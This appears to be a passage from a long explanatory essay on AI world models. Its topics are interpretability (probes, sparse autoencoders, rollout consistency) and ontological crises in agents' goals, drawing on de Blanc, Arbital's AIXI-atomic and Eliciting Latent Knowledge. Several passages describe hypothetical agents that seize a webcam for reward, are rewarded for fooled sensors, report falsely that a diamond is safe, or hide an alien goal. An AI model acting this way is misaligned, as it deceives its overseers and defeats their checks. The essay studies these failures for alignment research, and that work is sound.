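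The formula works because friction on a dry warehouse floor is stable and well understood. The Mars rover's team also knew which quantities mattered, could not collect millions of practice runs on Mars, and had only a slow processor for planning. Factory robots in fixed cells and many control systems are in a similar position. But when the warehouse floor gets oily, the formula with the old μ gives the wrong distance, and the error can be corrected only if someone thought to have friction measured again.

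### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that this advantage never lasts. Building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then stalls, and general methods that make better use of growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, overtake the system. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

ARC-AGI-3 mostly fits this pattern. In July, models with elaborate harnesses scored far higher than bare models. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with only a general way to keep its reasoning added. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won the first round of the open competition, found that hand-crafted tools hurt its model and that its gains came from better base models and from using images as well as text. The third-placed entry's best run had all its extra machinery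 switched off.

The other cases fit less well. AlphaZero's exact rules didn't hold it back in chess, where MuZero only matched it. Learning can't improve a model that is already correct and complete, so the lesson applies mainly where the designers' knowledge is incomplete. It also assumes that computing power and data keep growing. A rover can't get a new processor on Mars, and a robot can't safely collect enough examples of hitting people to learn from. "Always" is therefore too strong, though the range of tasks where hand-built models win has shrunk considerably since 2019.

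A learned system can also outperform hand-built methods without replacing the vocabulary. Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat the best classical planner on the planning benchmark using the same PDDL files and predicates.

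## Whether people can read the model

Learned models now match hand-written ones on most tasks, so the case for a fixed vocabulary rests more on readability. An engineer who opens the warehouse robot's PDDL file finds names such as door-open and holding-box, which seem to show at once what the model represents. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the names create much of this impression.

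### What a variable's name proves

Wentworth starts from a well-known causal model. The season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on the variables' names, so the same model could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how those affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. The calculations would be the same if the names were random strings, but the model would look far less readable.

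The same goes for the warehouse file. This is the "pick up" action with every name replaced:

```
(:action g1
  :parameters   (?a - g2)
  :precondition (and (g3 ?a) (g4 ?a))
  :effect       (and (g5) (not (g4 ?a))))
```

With all the names replaced this way, a classical planner finds the same 12-step plan, but a person can no longer tell what the action is. It could be a robot picking up a box. It could equally be a purchase, where the customer (g3) and the item (g4) are in the same shop, and afterwards the customer owns the item (g5) and the shop no longer has it.

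The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He criticised colleagues who named a procedure UNDERSTAND and then assumed that it understood something. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

For Wentworth, interpreting a model means working out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. In a neural network, this could mean finding a neuron that reliably responds to trees. In a symbolic model, it means ignoring the label "tree" and establishing what the node actually tracks, which Wentworth considers just as hard. Labels can mislead, as with the burger robot's clear5, which turned out to mean that the robot's hands were empty. Wentworth even suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody thinks they understand an unlabelled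 neuron.

Language-model planners are a partial exception because they do use the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly fewer planning tasks when random strings replaced the names. But a misleading name is more harmful with these planners, because it can mislead the planner as well as the engineer.

### Fewer parts and easier repairs

Several replies under Wentworth's post accept that names prove little, but argue that symbolic models still leave less to work out. One commenter imagines a problem that takes N unlabelled parameters with deep learning and M with a probabilistic program, where M is much smaller. The program is easier to read if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but nobody can read either model if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion. If working out what one parameter stands for takes ten minutes, a person working full-time would need under an hour for five parameters, about five months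 for 5,000, and over 80 million years for a trillion.

Another argument from the discussion is that researchers would make major progress if they discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference over many variables, even if they didn't yet know what the variables meant. Designers who build a system as an explicit probabilistic model know its algorithm from the start.

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming adds that designers choose the set of models that learning can select from. SAM learning, for example, can only produce preconditions and effects made of the designers' predicates, so everything it learns about the warehouse is a statement about rooms, boxes and doors. The commenter also lists large symbolic models that are useful and readable, including the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator, although no one person understands all of either.

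Critics in the thread doubt that this scales. People wrote those programs piece by piece, and each covers a limited subject. A learned model of the whole world would also need to represent fashion rules and a physicist's hunches about which technique to try. One commenter expects such a model to have billions of unlabelled nodes and sees no way to name them in English automatically.

Symbolic models are also easier to repair. If an engineer wires the contact switch to the wrong door, door-open will be wrong, which is consistent with Wentworth's argument. But the engineer can find the error by opening the door and watching one variable, then fix it by moving a wire, without changing the rest of the model. If a latent state misrepresents the door across 32 numbers, the usual remedy is more training, which can change how the model represents everything else.

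Wentworth is right that a variable's name is not evidence of what it tracks, and that someone has to test the variable against the world whoever chose it. But the amount of testing can differ enormously, as the replies show. The warehouse model has only three variables, and an engineer who has tested their grounding can read the preconditions and effects directly. This advantage shrinks as the model grows or as training chooses more of the predicates.

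### Reading a latent state with probes

The most common tool for reading a latent state is a probe, a small predictor trained to read a known quantity out of it. Researchers freeze the world model and run it on recordings for which they know the true value, for example the angle of a door. They then fit a formula to the latent coordinates z:

estimate = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + b

They score it on recordings that they left out of the fitting:

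R² = 1 − Σ(true value − estimate)² / Σ(true value − average)²

A linear probe estimates a variable as a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's representation, with the weights fitted to known values of that variable. It scores 1 if its estimates are perfect, 0 if it always gives the average, and below 0 if it does worse than that. Fitting the weights lets the probe undo the rotation that JEPA training leaves undetermined. Klindt and colleagues note that linear probes can recover the true variables exactly only if the representation is a linear function of them, so their theorem about Gaussian worlds also describes when such probes work perfectly.

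Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two models trained on Atari games. IRIS predicts each frame as a sequence of discrete codes, and DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion network. The true values came from the game's memory. These are the best linear scores for Breakout, with a probe on the raw pixels for comparison:

| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
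| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of what the models learned, because a linear formula can compute both from the raw pixels. The ball result is more informative because the raw-pixel probe fails on it. But an R² of 0.58 means the typical error is about 65% of the ball's normal spread (√0.42 ≈ 0.65). In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

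### What a successful probe leaves open

A latent state can contain information that the model never uses, so Zhang also pushed IRIS's internal state along the directions the probe had found and measured how much the predictions changed. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96. Pushing along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of pushing along the ball directions. This suggests that the model uses the information, but almost any large enough push would disturb the predictions. The evidence would be stronger if a push meant to move the ball two centimetres to the left did that in the predictions.

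A probe may also detect something other than what its builders intended. Suppose the vase in room 4 broke on the day the warehouse installed new lamps. Every recording with a broken vase also has the new lighting, so a probe trained on the recordings can score perfectly by detecting the lighting. If someone later replaces the vase, that probe will still report that it is broken.

For rare events, even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. If one image in 1,000 shows a broken vase, and the probe is right 99% of the time on images both with and without one, it will raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 images. Researchers can also train a probe only for quantities they have thought of and labelled. If they don't think of the vase, they won't build a probe for it, just as nobody added a variable for it to the hand-written model.

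Other methods don't require people to choose the quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder, for example, approximates each latent vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

loss = ‖z − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|

The dictionary entries are the vectors dᵢ, and the penalty keeps most of the amounts aᵢ at zero. Researchers then try to name each entry from the situations in which it is active, so Wentworth's problem applies to the new labels too. Liu tried a coarser method on V-JEPA 2, sorting its latent vectors into eight symbols without using any labels. The symbols differed between contrasting kinds of action by far more than chance would explain, but they carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which kind of action a clip showed, out of a possible 3 bits for eight symbols.

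Decoders produce pictures that are easy to look at, but they can fill in details that the latent state lacks, such as an intact vase.

Circuit analysis means finding the part of the network that does a particular job. In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) found small subnetworks that store and use the agent's memories. As little as 0.16% of the parameters was enough to keep full task performance, and edits based on these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This is stronger evidence than a probe's, because the researchers changed what the agent did. But in a version with 17 million parameters, 0.16% is still about 27,000 parameters, far too many to interpret one by one.

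### Physics without physics variables

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked inside video models for a few numbers that work like the speed and direction variables of a physics engine. They studied V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, which is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a video. Using pairs of videos, they tested whether probes on each layer could tell a physically possible event from an impossible one, such as a cube turning into a cone. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from chance to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output, so someone who probes only the final layer may miss information the network has.

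Joseph and colleagues then used simulated videos of a single moving ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from the model's earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. A single probe read the direction well, but the model held copies of that information in 40 to 50 independent features. When the researchers adjusted only the feature the probe had found, the represented direction was still more than 80° from the target on average. Adjusting all the features brought the error below half a degree.

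The features for direction barely overlapped with those that distinguished possible from impossible videos. A physics engine would use the same velocity variable for both tasks. The two abilities did, however, share some mechanisms. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed short-range attention in the layers where both appear, the score for reading direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while image classification hardly changed. They conclude that these models make physical predictions without compact physical variables. They studied only two families of video encoders, and note that a network trained on physics simulations did have simple controls for physical phenomena.

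Researchers can also learn about a model without locating any variable in it. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) compared what V-JEPA predicted with what happened next and used the difference as a measure of surprise. This measure reliably separated physically possible videos from impossible ones. High surprise shows that an event conflicts with one of the model's expectations, but not which one.

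### High reward from unfaithful models

Probes usually examine the state the model computes from the current observation, but planning depends on the states it predicts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, call a model faithful if two routes lead to the same latent state:

predict(encode(situation now), action) = encode(situation after the action)

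On the left, the model encodes the present and imagines the action. On the right, the action happens and the model encodes the result. If the two sides agree at every step, an imagined trip stays in line with the real one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure this with latent rollout consistency (LRC). They start the model in a recorded episode, let it predict H steps ahead using the recorded actions, and compare the prediction with the encoding of what was actually recorded. Their formula simplifies to

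LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(actual encoding − predicted encoding)² / Σ(actual encoding − average encoding)²

The sums cover all episodes and all latent coordinates. Suppose there is one coordinate and three episodes, with actual encodings of 1, 2 and 3 and predictions of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The LRC is 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%.

The researchers tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simulated tasks. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright. In CartPole, it does this by moving a cart under the pole. In Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. They trained some versions of each model with the true physical state (positions, angles and velocities) as input and others with only images. LeWorldModel learns without rewards and has no policy, so they added a planner that used a decoder trained on the true states.

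The table gives the results for CartPole, where the maximum reward is 1,000. Rewards marked with an asterisk come from separate runs in *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026). The velocity error is a velocity probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
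| DreamerV3 | State | 95.2% | 2.3% | 871 |
| DreamerV3 | Pixels | 63.8% | 9.5% | 899* |
| TD-MPC2 | State | 97.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Pixels | 29.6% | 11.5% | 894* |
| LeWorldModel | State | 100.0% | 0.7% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | Pixels | 96.7% | 10.2% | 151 |

TD-MPC2 performed the task as well from pixels as from the true state, although its predictions from pixels were far worse. LeWorldModel predicted well from pixels over ten steps but failed the task. The contrast was even sharper over 30 steps in an experiment where both models started from a single image and the true velocities. TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 5.0% and a reward of 865, while LeWorldModel had an LRC of 94.4% and a reward of 195.

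TD-MPC2 can succeed with poor long-range predictions because it plans only a few steps ahead, uses a learned value estimate for the rest, and replans after each new image. LeWorldModel's planner has to find a route to the goal by prediction alone, and swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps. The study's abstract concludes that none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the environment, which is true only for image input. When given the true state instead of images, LeWorldModel earned 757 with an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps.

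These results show that an overseer can learn only a limited amount by decoding an agent's imagined future. For TD-MPC2 with image input, the decoded future could differ considerably from what then happens, even while the agent performs almost perfectly.

Part of the difficulty is that a single image doesn't show velocity. Providing the true velocities at the start raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC from 29.6% to 80.8%, but DreamerV3's fell to 37.9%. In another experiment, LeWorldModel received the five numbers of the CartPole state after a small invertible network had scrambled them without losing any information. The model solved the task with no scrambling or one layer of it, but failed with two.

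Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model. They tested only three families of models, on simple tasks without randomness. The test episodes used partly random actions, which a trained agent may rarely choose, so some of the error may come from unfamiliar situations, as with MuZero. Unfamiliar situations can't explain all of the error, because the versions with state input did well on the same kind of episodes.

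LRC also doesn't detect what the model's encoder leaves out, because it compares the model only with that encoder. If the encoder ignores the vase, the model can score 100% without representing it.

Schmidt and colleagues built world2vec to be faithful. Training rolls the model forward 10 to 40 steps and penalises the error at every step, so that small errors show up as they accumulate. Its better version had an average LRC of 97.7% after one second across the three tasks, compared with 52.3% for DreamerV3 and 15.5% for TD-MPC2, although it has only about 300,000 parameters. It scored 826 on Pendulum and 895 on Reacher but only 232 on CartPole. A variant describes the rate of change of each latent coordinate as a sum of simple terms such as z₁ and z₁z₂, which people can read as an equation, though they would still have to establish what z₁ represents.

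### Whether different learners find the same concepts

Reading learned models would be much easier if they tended to use the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will, because the concepts reflect structure in the world and not only in the learner. In *Research Agenda* (2025), the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis explains the idea in terms of redundancy. A high-level variable is the information that many low-level parts share, and once it is known, those parts are independent of each other:

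p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | door) = p(x₁ | door) × p(x₂ | door) × … × p(xₙ | door)

Suppose each of 100 pixels correctly indicates, 80% of the time, whether the door is open, and their errors are independent. Any 50 of them together show almost with certainty whether it is open. Two learners that see different halves of the picture can therefore both discover the same variable, and neither would gain much by learning a different one.

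There is some evidence for this. IRIS and DIAMOND work very differently, but linear probes can read the ball's position from both. Joseph and colleagues found that neurons for motion direction in video models form a ring of preferred directions, much like neurons in the primate visual cortex. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that physical information was most accessible in the middle to late layers of three differently trained video models, including a diffusion model, though similar locations in the network are weaker evidence than similar concepts.

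Schmidt and colleagues measured convergence more directly. They trained each model several times and checked how well a linear formula could translate one run's latent state into another's. The agreement was 99.5% for LeWorldModel and above 95% for world2vec, but 87.5% for TD-MPC2 and 43.4% for DreamerV3. DreamerV3's runs may have more in common than a linear formula can capture. Different runs can also share a representation without predicting well in it, since LeWorldModel's one-second LRC was 0.0% in the same tests.

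The main evidence against the hypothesis is that the training objective influences what a model represents. Nothing in the training of a value-equivalent model makes it represent the vase, however many pixels show it. Joseph and colleagues found that direction, which a physicist would treat as one variable, was spread across dozens of features. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that even where theory guarantees that a JEPA model recovers the true variables up to a rotation, each coordinate can still be a mixture of them. So far the results support a weaker version of the hypothesis, that learners with similar objectives often retain similar information, but not necessarily in the units people use. Even if a model shared all of people's concepts, designers would still have to attach its goal to the right one.

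### A world model built to be read

Ruthenis wants to use natural abstractions to build a powerful world model with no agent attached. People would consult it for knowledge that could make advanced AI safe, such as a full method for interpreting neural networks. The model would be written in symbols, and reading it would be like understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

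The plan relies on compression. A program would look for the shortest exact description of a large and varied dataset, measured in a language people understand, such as Python:

total length = length of the definitions + length of the data described with them

Describing 1,000 doors separately, at 200 characters each, would take 200,000 characters. Defining a door once in 500 characters and adding 20 characters of detail for each one would take only 20,500. The shortest description of the data should therefore define general concepts once and build others from them. It may use concepts that nobody has today. Ruthenis argues that people could still learn them, because the shortest way to define an unfamiliar concept would be a chain of simple steps from familiar ones. Including an opaque neural network would make the description much longer, because each parameter adds to the length.

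Ruthenis offers human thought as evidence that this is possible. People understand an economy or a human body by dividing it into parts that fit into working memory. Ruthenis argues that earlier symbolic learning systems failed because searching through symbolic structures is a bad way to learn. The proposal therefore requires only the final output to be symbolic and leaves open how to find it.

The main uncertainty is whether the shortest description is readable. Some knowledge, such as what makes a face recognisable, may have no short definition in terms people understand. The probabilistic programming researcher who replied to Wentworth also thought that making a model readable might make it less capable with low-level visual patterns. No general procedure can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so a real system would have to use a fairly short one, which might contain opaque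 parts. Ruthenis expects some unreadable shortcuts but thinks practical fixes can deal with them. Ruthenis also acknowledges that the process that builds the model would need to be powerful, and that making it safe may be harder than expected.

In September 2025, Ruthenis estimated that the work would take three to five years, or at most a decade. The theory for learning an abstraction from many examples of it was already well developed. But the same concept can appear in very different data, as when "selection pressure" describes both evolution and company behaviour, and Ruthenis had no formal method for recognising it in each new form. The problem is circular, because a system must already know a concept to recognise the many examples it needs to learn it from. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for assembling the first datasets.

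## What happens to a goal when the model's terms change

When designers can read a model, they can write a goal in its terms, but the goal works only as long as those terms stay in use. The simplest way to write one is a utility function, which gives each state a number, higher for better states. For the goal "the box is in room 2", it gives 1 to the 20 warehouse states in which the box is there and 0 to the other 200. Suppose the engineers replace the three hand-written variables with a latent state of 32 numbers because it predicts better. The utility function is a table of the old 220 states, so it has no entry for any state of the new model. The planner can still predict where each action leads, but it has no way to rank the results.

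Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). One example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal refers to the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the new model may not include atoms, and it is no longer obvious which of the new model's states have the right temperature. De Blanc thought designers would have to deal with such replacements, because an agent that can never revise its vocabulary is not very powerful.

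*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes changes in granularity from changes in context. Dividing room 4 into four quarters would be a change in granularity, since the model would describe the same building in more detail. Starting to store medicine in the warehouse would be a change in context, since the level of detail could stay the same but "delivered" might now have to mean "delivered cold". A better model can also show that the thing a goal refers to doesn't exist, as when someone asks an agent to find a sister they don't have.

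In 2016 Pärnpuu wrote that the problem had no practical importance yet, because programmers made such changes by hand. Some agents now make these changes themselves. *OPINE-World* (2026) presents an agent for the ARC-AGI-3 games that works out its own list of objects, types, properties and relations from the screen, and estimates how uncertain it is about the objects. It treats the goal the same way, as a set of candidate goals and a reward program. This is manageable in a game because the agent can test a revised goal against the reward the game gives. A robot that has to keep a vase intact usually has no such outside check.

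### Translating the old goal into the new model

De Blanc proposed a way to carry the old utilities over automatically. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. For each action, a table T gives the probabilities of moving between states. A single table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old and new models must have the same actions and observations.

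The method looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

new utility(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) × old utility(old state)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. For example, one could take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of moving right there, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same answer as predicting the move in the new model directly. Writing T₀ and A₀ for the old model and T₁ and A₁ for the new one, the method minimises

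Σ over actions [KL(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + KL(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹)] + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Each product applies its maps from right to left, and KL is the same measure as in DreamerV3's loss. (The paper prints extra factors in the last two terms, but its text describes the version given here, and with the extra factors the tables would not have matching sizes.)

De Blanc tested this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five locations. A hill-climbing program, which makes repeated small improvements to a random starting guess, found several solutions. The table shows the best of ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old locations are worth 0, 1, 2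 and 3.

| New location | Matching old location | Utility, original goal | Utility, second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to match because they look different from everywhere else. If φ matched the new right end to the old one with probability only 1/2, the observation terms would grow by ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

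De Blanc observes that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original, but a round trip from the new middle location ends where it started only 28% of the time. The change preserves a goal about the ends of the corridor much better than a goal about the middle.

De Blanc also mentions a second, less plausible answer, that perhaps the agent should stop one step short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. That would be correct if the designers had wanted the agent three steps from the left end, perhaps because a charger is there. The old utility function doesn't record whether they meant that spot or the right end, because the two were the same place in the old model. The translation also keeps the old model's omissions. If the new warehouse model distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one, both states correspond to the same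 old states, so both get the same utility.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. The method doesn't cover continuous models, time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors or motors. The paper also leaves open how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Knowing this might help in building agents that share those values.

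The method has a more serious weakness when sensors can be fooled. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) point out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that it would match a state with tampered sensors to the state those sensors appear to show. Suppose the robot's new model includes the possibility that room 2 is empty and a photograph of the box hangs in front of its camera. The old model has no such state. The old state that best reproduces the camera readings is "the box is in room 2", so the translation gives the photograph state a utility of 1. Christiano and colleagues add that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to solve the worst case.

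Others have questioned whether a program should have to construct φ from the two models alone. The evidence that leads scientists to a new theory usually also shows how it relates to the old one. The experiments that revealed atomic nuclei, for example, were experiments on atoms. Another suggestion is to let the agent predict with any model but evaluate results only in its original vocabulary. That would keep the goal well defined, but the agent would still need a map from its predictions to that vocabulary, and an error in the map would have the same effect as before.

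Small errors in translating a goal into the model's new terms could be more dangerous than large ones. If a large error gives the agent an alien goal, people may notice that its behaviour makes no sense. If the new goal is only a slightly distorted version of the old one, the agent may behave as expected until it reaches a situation where the distortions matter. However, a capable agent might hide an alien goal, so people can't rely on strange behaviour to reveal large errors.

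### Keeping the old vocabulary

Designers could avoid translation by never changing the vocabulary. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, examines this choice with a thought experiment about an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple, so that nobody has to define anything as complicated as human welfare. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

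AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every program that could predict its observations and rewards from its actions, and it chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of those programs may contain a detailed model of the world, but they can store it in any form, so there is no general rule for finding what represents diamonds in them. The only part of a program with a known meaning is its output, which predicts what the webcam will show. If the designers rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI could earn the reward by taking control of the webcam and showing it pictures.

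Arbital therefore restricts the hypotheses. The new agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in 1900. Every hypothesis uses the same format, in which the number 6 marks a carbon atom and a list after each atom names the atoms bonded to it. A short program can then count the diamond in any simulated universe. The agent works as follows:

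1. It gives each possible atomic universe a starting probability.
2. It uses a fixed rule to convert the light that reaches a simulated webcam into predicted webcam data.
3. It compares these predictions with the real data and updates the probabilities.
4. For each action, it counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms in each predicted future.
5. It chooses the action with the highest expected count.

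The expected count for an action is

expected diamond = Σ over universes p(universe | observations) × diamond count after the action

This works until the agent observes something its designers didn't know about. The real universe follows quantum physics, and no hypothesis in AIXI-atomic's collection describes such a universe directly. But a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The agent's best explanation of its data becomes a gigantic computer built from classical atoms that runs a quantum simulation and sends the results to the webcam.

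Such a strange hypothesis can become more likely than an ordinary one if it predicts observations better. Suppose the agent halves a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, and the computer hypothesis takes 10,000 more bits to describe than an ordinary atomic universe. The computer hypothesis then starts out less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But if it assigns twice the probability to each quantum measurement result the agent observes, the two hypotheses are equally likely after 10,000 measurements. After 20 more, the computer hypothesis is about a million times likelier.

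AIXI-atomic then tries to maximise the diamond in the universe outside the imagined computer, since that is where its model has carbon atoms. In that model, real diamonds are only patterns inside the simulation, so they don't count. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do, but it has no reason to make real diamonds.

This is an example of re-encoding, which means representing something the vocabulary has no variable for by combining variables meant for other things. AIXI-atomic has no variable for a quantum field, so it represents one with arrangements of atoms. Much smaller models can re-encode too. Twenty spare yes-or-no variables are enough to distinguish about a million situations, whatever the designers intended the variables to mean. But a model needs both spare capacity and dynamics flexible enough to use it, so the original warehouse planner, with 220 states and hand-written rules,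 could do very little re-encoding.

Arbital compares AIXI-atomic to an agent that believes in quantum universes but only cares about carbon that is a basic ingredient of reality. Suppose such an agent assigns 99.9999% probability to universes where nothing it does changes its utility, and 0.0001% to atomic universes. If one action makes 10 diamonds in the atomic universes and another makes 20, the expected values are 0.00001 and 0.00002. The agent chooses the second action, whatever that action does in the other universes.

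### Whether the problem comes from the example

A commenter in an early online discussion of ontological crises pointed out that an agent never has the crisis de Blanc described if its designers write its hypotheses and utility function in the same vocabulary, because the agent can't abandon that vocabulary. When the world doesn't fit, the agent either becomes increasingly confused or, if its hypotheses are expressive enough, models the new observations using the old terms. In both cases the utility function still applies, although it may no longer match what its designers intended.

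The two cases therefore call for different remedies. The difficulty for De Blanc's agent is translating between its two models, while AIXI-atomic has no second model to translate into. AIXI-atomic's failure is also harder to notice, because its count of carbon atoms still gives a number at every step, whereas a program that looks up a missing table entry stops with an error.

Comments on the Arbital article raise a broader objection, that the problem arises only because someone wrote the goal directly into a hand-specified model. (The archived page doesn't show who wrote them.) With an indirect specification, the agent would learn from experience what a word such as "programmer" refers to. If it later adopted a new theory of physics, it could use the same learning process to find what the word refers to under that theory, and its existing beliefs about programmers could even help. On this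 view, people are tempted to write the definition of diamond by hand because it is so easy to define, though everyone already agrees that this approach would fail for real values. The commenter reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same response. According to the comments, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the problem, fell back on a subtler, unpublished justification when pressed.

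People can usually still identify everyday objects when theories in physics change. Chemists, for example, kept using the word "carbon" after the discovery of the nucleus. But a goal specified indirectly still has to pick out the right thing in the agent's model, and Christiano and colleagues show how training can pick out the wrong one. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough that they know the right answers.

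Two different reporters would pass this training. One translates the predictor's internal knowledge into an answer, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If people judged all 10,000 training examples correctly, both reporters would get all 10,000 right. Their answers differ only when a plan fools the camera in a way no person could detect, in which case the second reporter would report that the diamond is safe. A capable AI could probably predict easily what people would call a "company" or a "diamond", as some participants in later discussions argue, but the second reporter also predicts what people would say and still gets these cases wrong.

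Christiano and colleagues also consider helping the people understand more so that their labels improve. In the most ambitious version, people adopt the best predictive model that training can find. In the worst case, that model contains nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", and people can use it to label only the video itself. Like de Blanc's agent, they would then have a better model but no way to say which outcomes they want.

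The physics in these thought experiments may also make the problem look more remote than it is. Christiano and colleagues consider a deep mismatch in physics unlikely and worry more about messy differences, where the AI's variables are neither more nor less detailed than people's and may not look like concepts at all. According to an Arbital article, an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. A practical agent wouldn't track every atom. It would reason about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry, and it would keep revising how these levels fit together. When the article was written, nobody had proposed a formal theory for reasoning with such multi-level models.

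### Finding the goal again after a change

Ontology identification is the task of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model that may change. Proposed solutions differ in what they take as fixed: the form of the model, a description of the object, examples of it, or the people who can answer questions.

Arbital suggests "transparent priors", which restrict the agent to hypotheses in a form that another program can search, but that should still be general enough to describe any environment. A dynamic Bayesian network, for example, represents the world as variables that influence each other over time, so a goal can refer to "the cause of this picture", which has no clear meaning in an arbitrary program. *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents* (Da Costa, 2024) proposes a related class of sparse Bayesian networks that can approximate a wide range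 of random processes and may remain interpretable. But generality brings back re-encoding, because if the simplest network that fits the data simulates some other program, the diamonds are hidden again inside that program.

If the form of the model is clear enough, a program could search it for a description. To find diamond, it might look for things made of six each of three kinds of particle, and then for places where each of these things is bonded to four others. When the model changes, the program runs again, so nobody has to know in advance how the new model will represent diamond. But the description has to be right. Six protons, six neutrons and six electrons describe carbon-12, but about 1% of natural carbon atoms have a seventh neutron. An atom would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, so the program would miss about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond.

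When a model's terms change, whether something still counts toward the goal is a question about what people value, not about physics. Arbital compares it with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. A new definition of persons in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has to include chimpanzees or leave them out, and that decides how much their welfare matters. A response to the report by Christiano and colleagues gives another case. A diamond turned into its own mirror image would be as good as before, but a dog whose molecules were all mirrored would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth, even though it might look perfectly healthy. To extend "intact" and "healthy" to such cases, a program needs information about what people want from diamonds and dogs.

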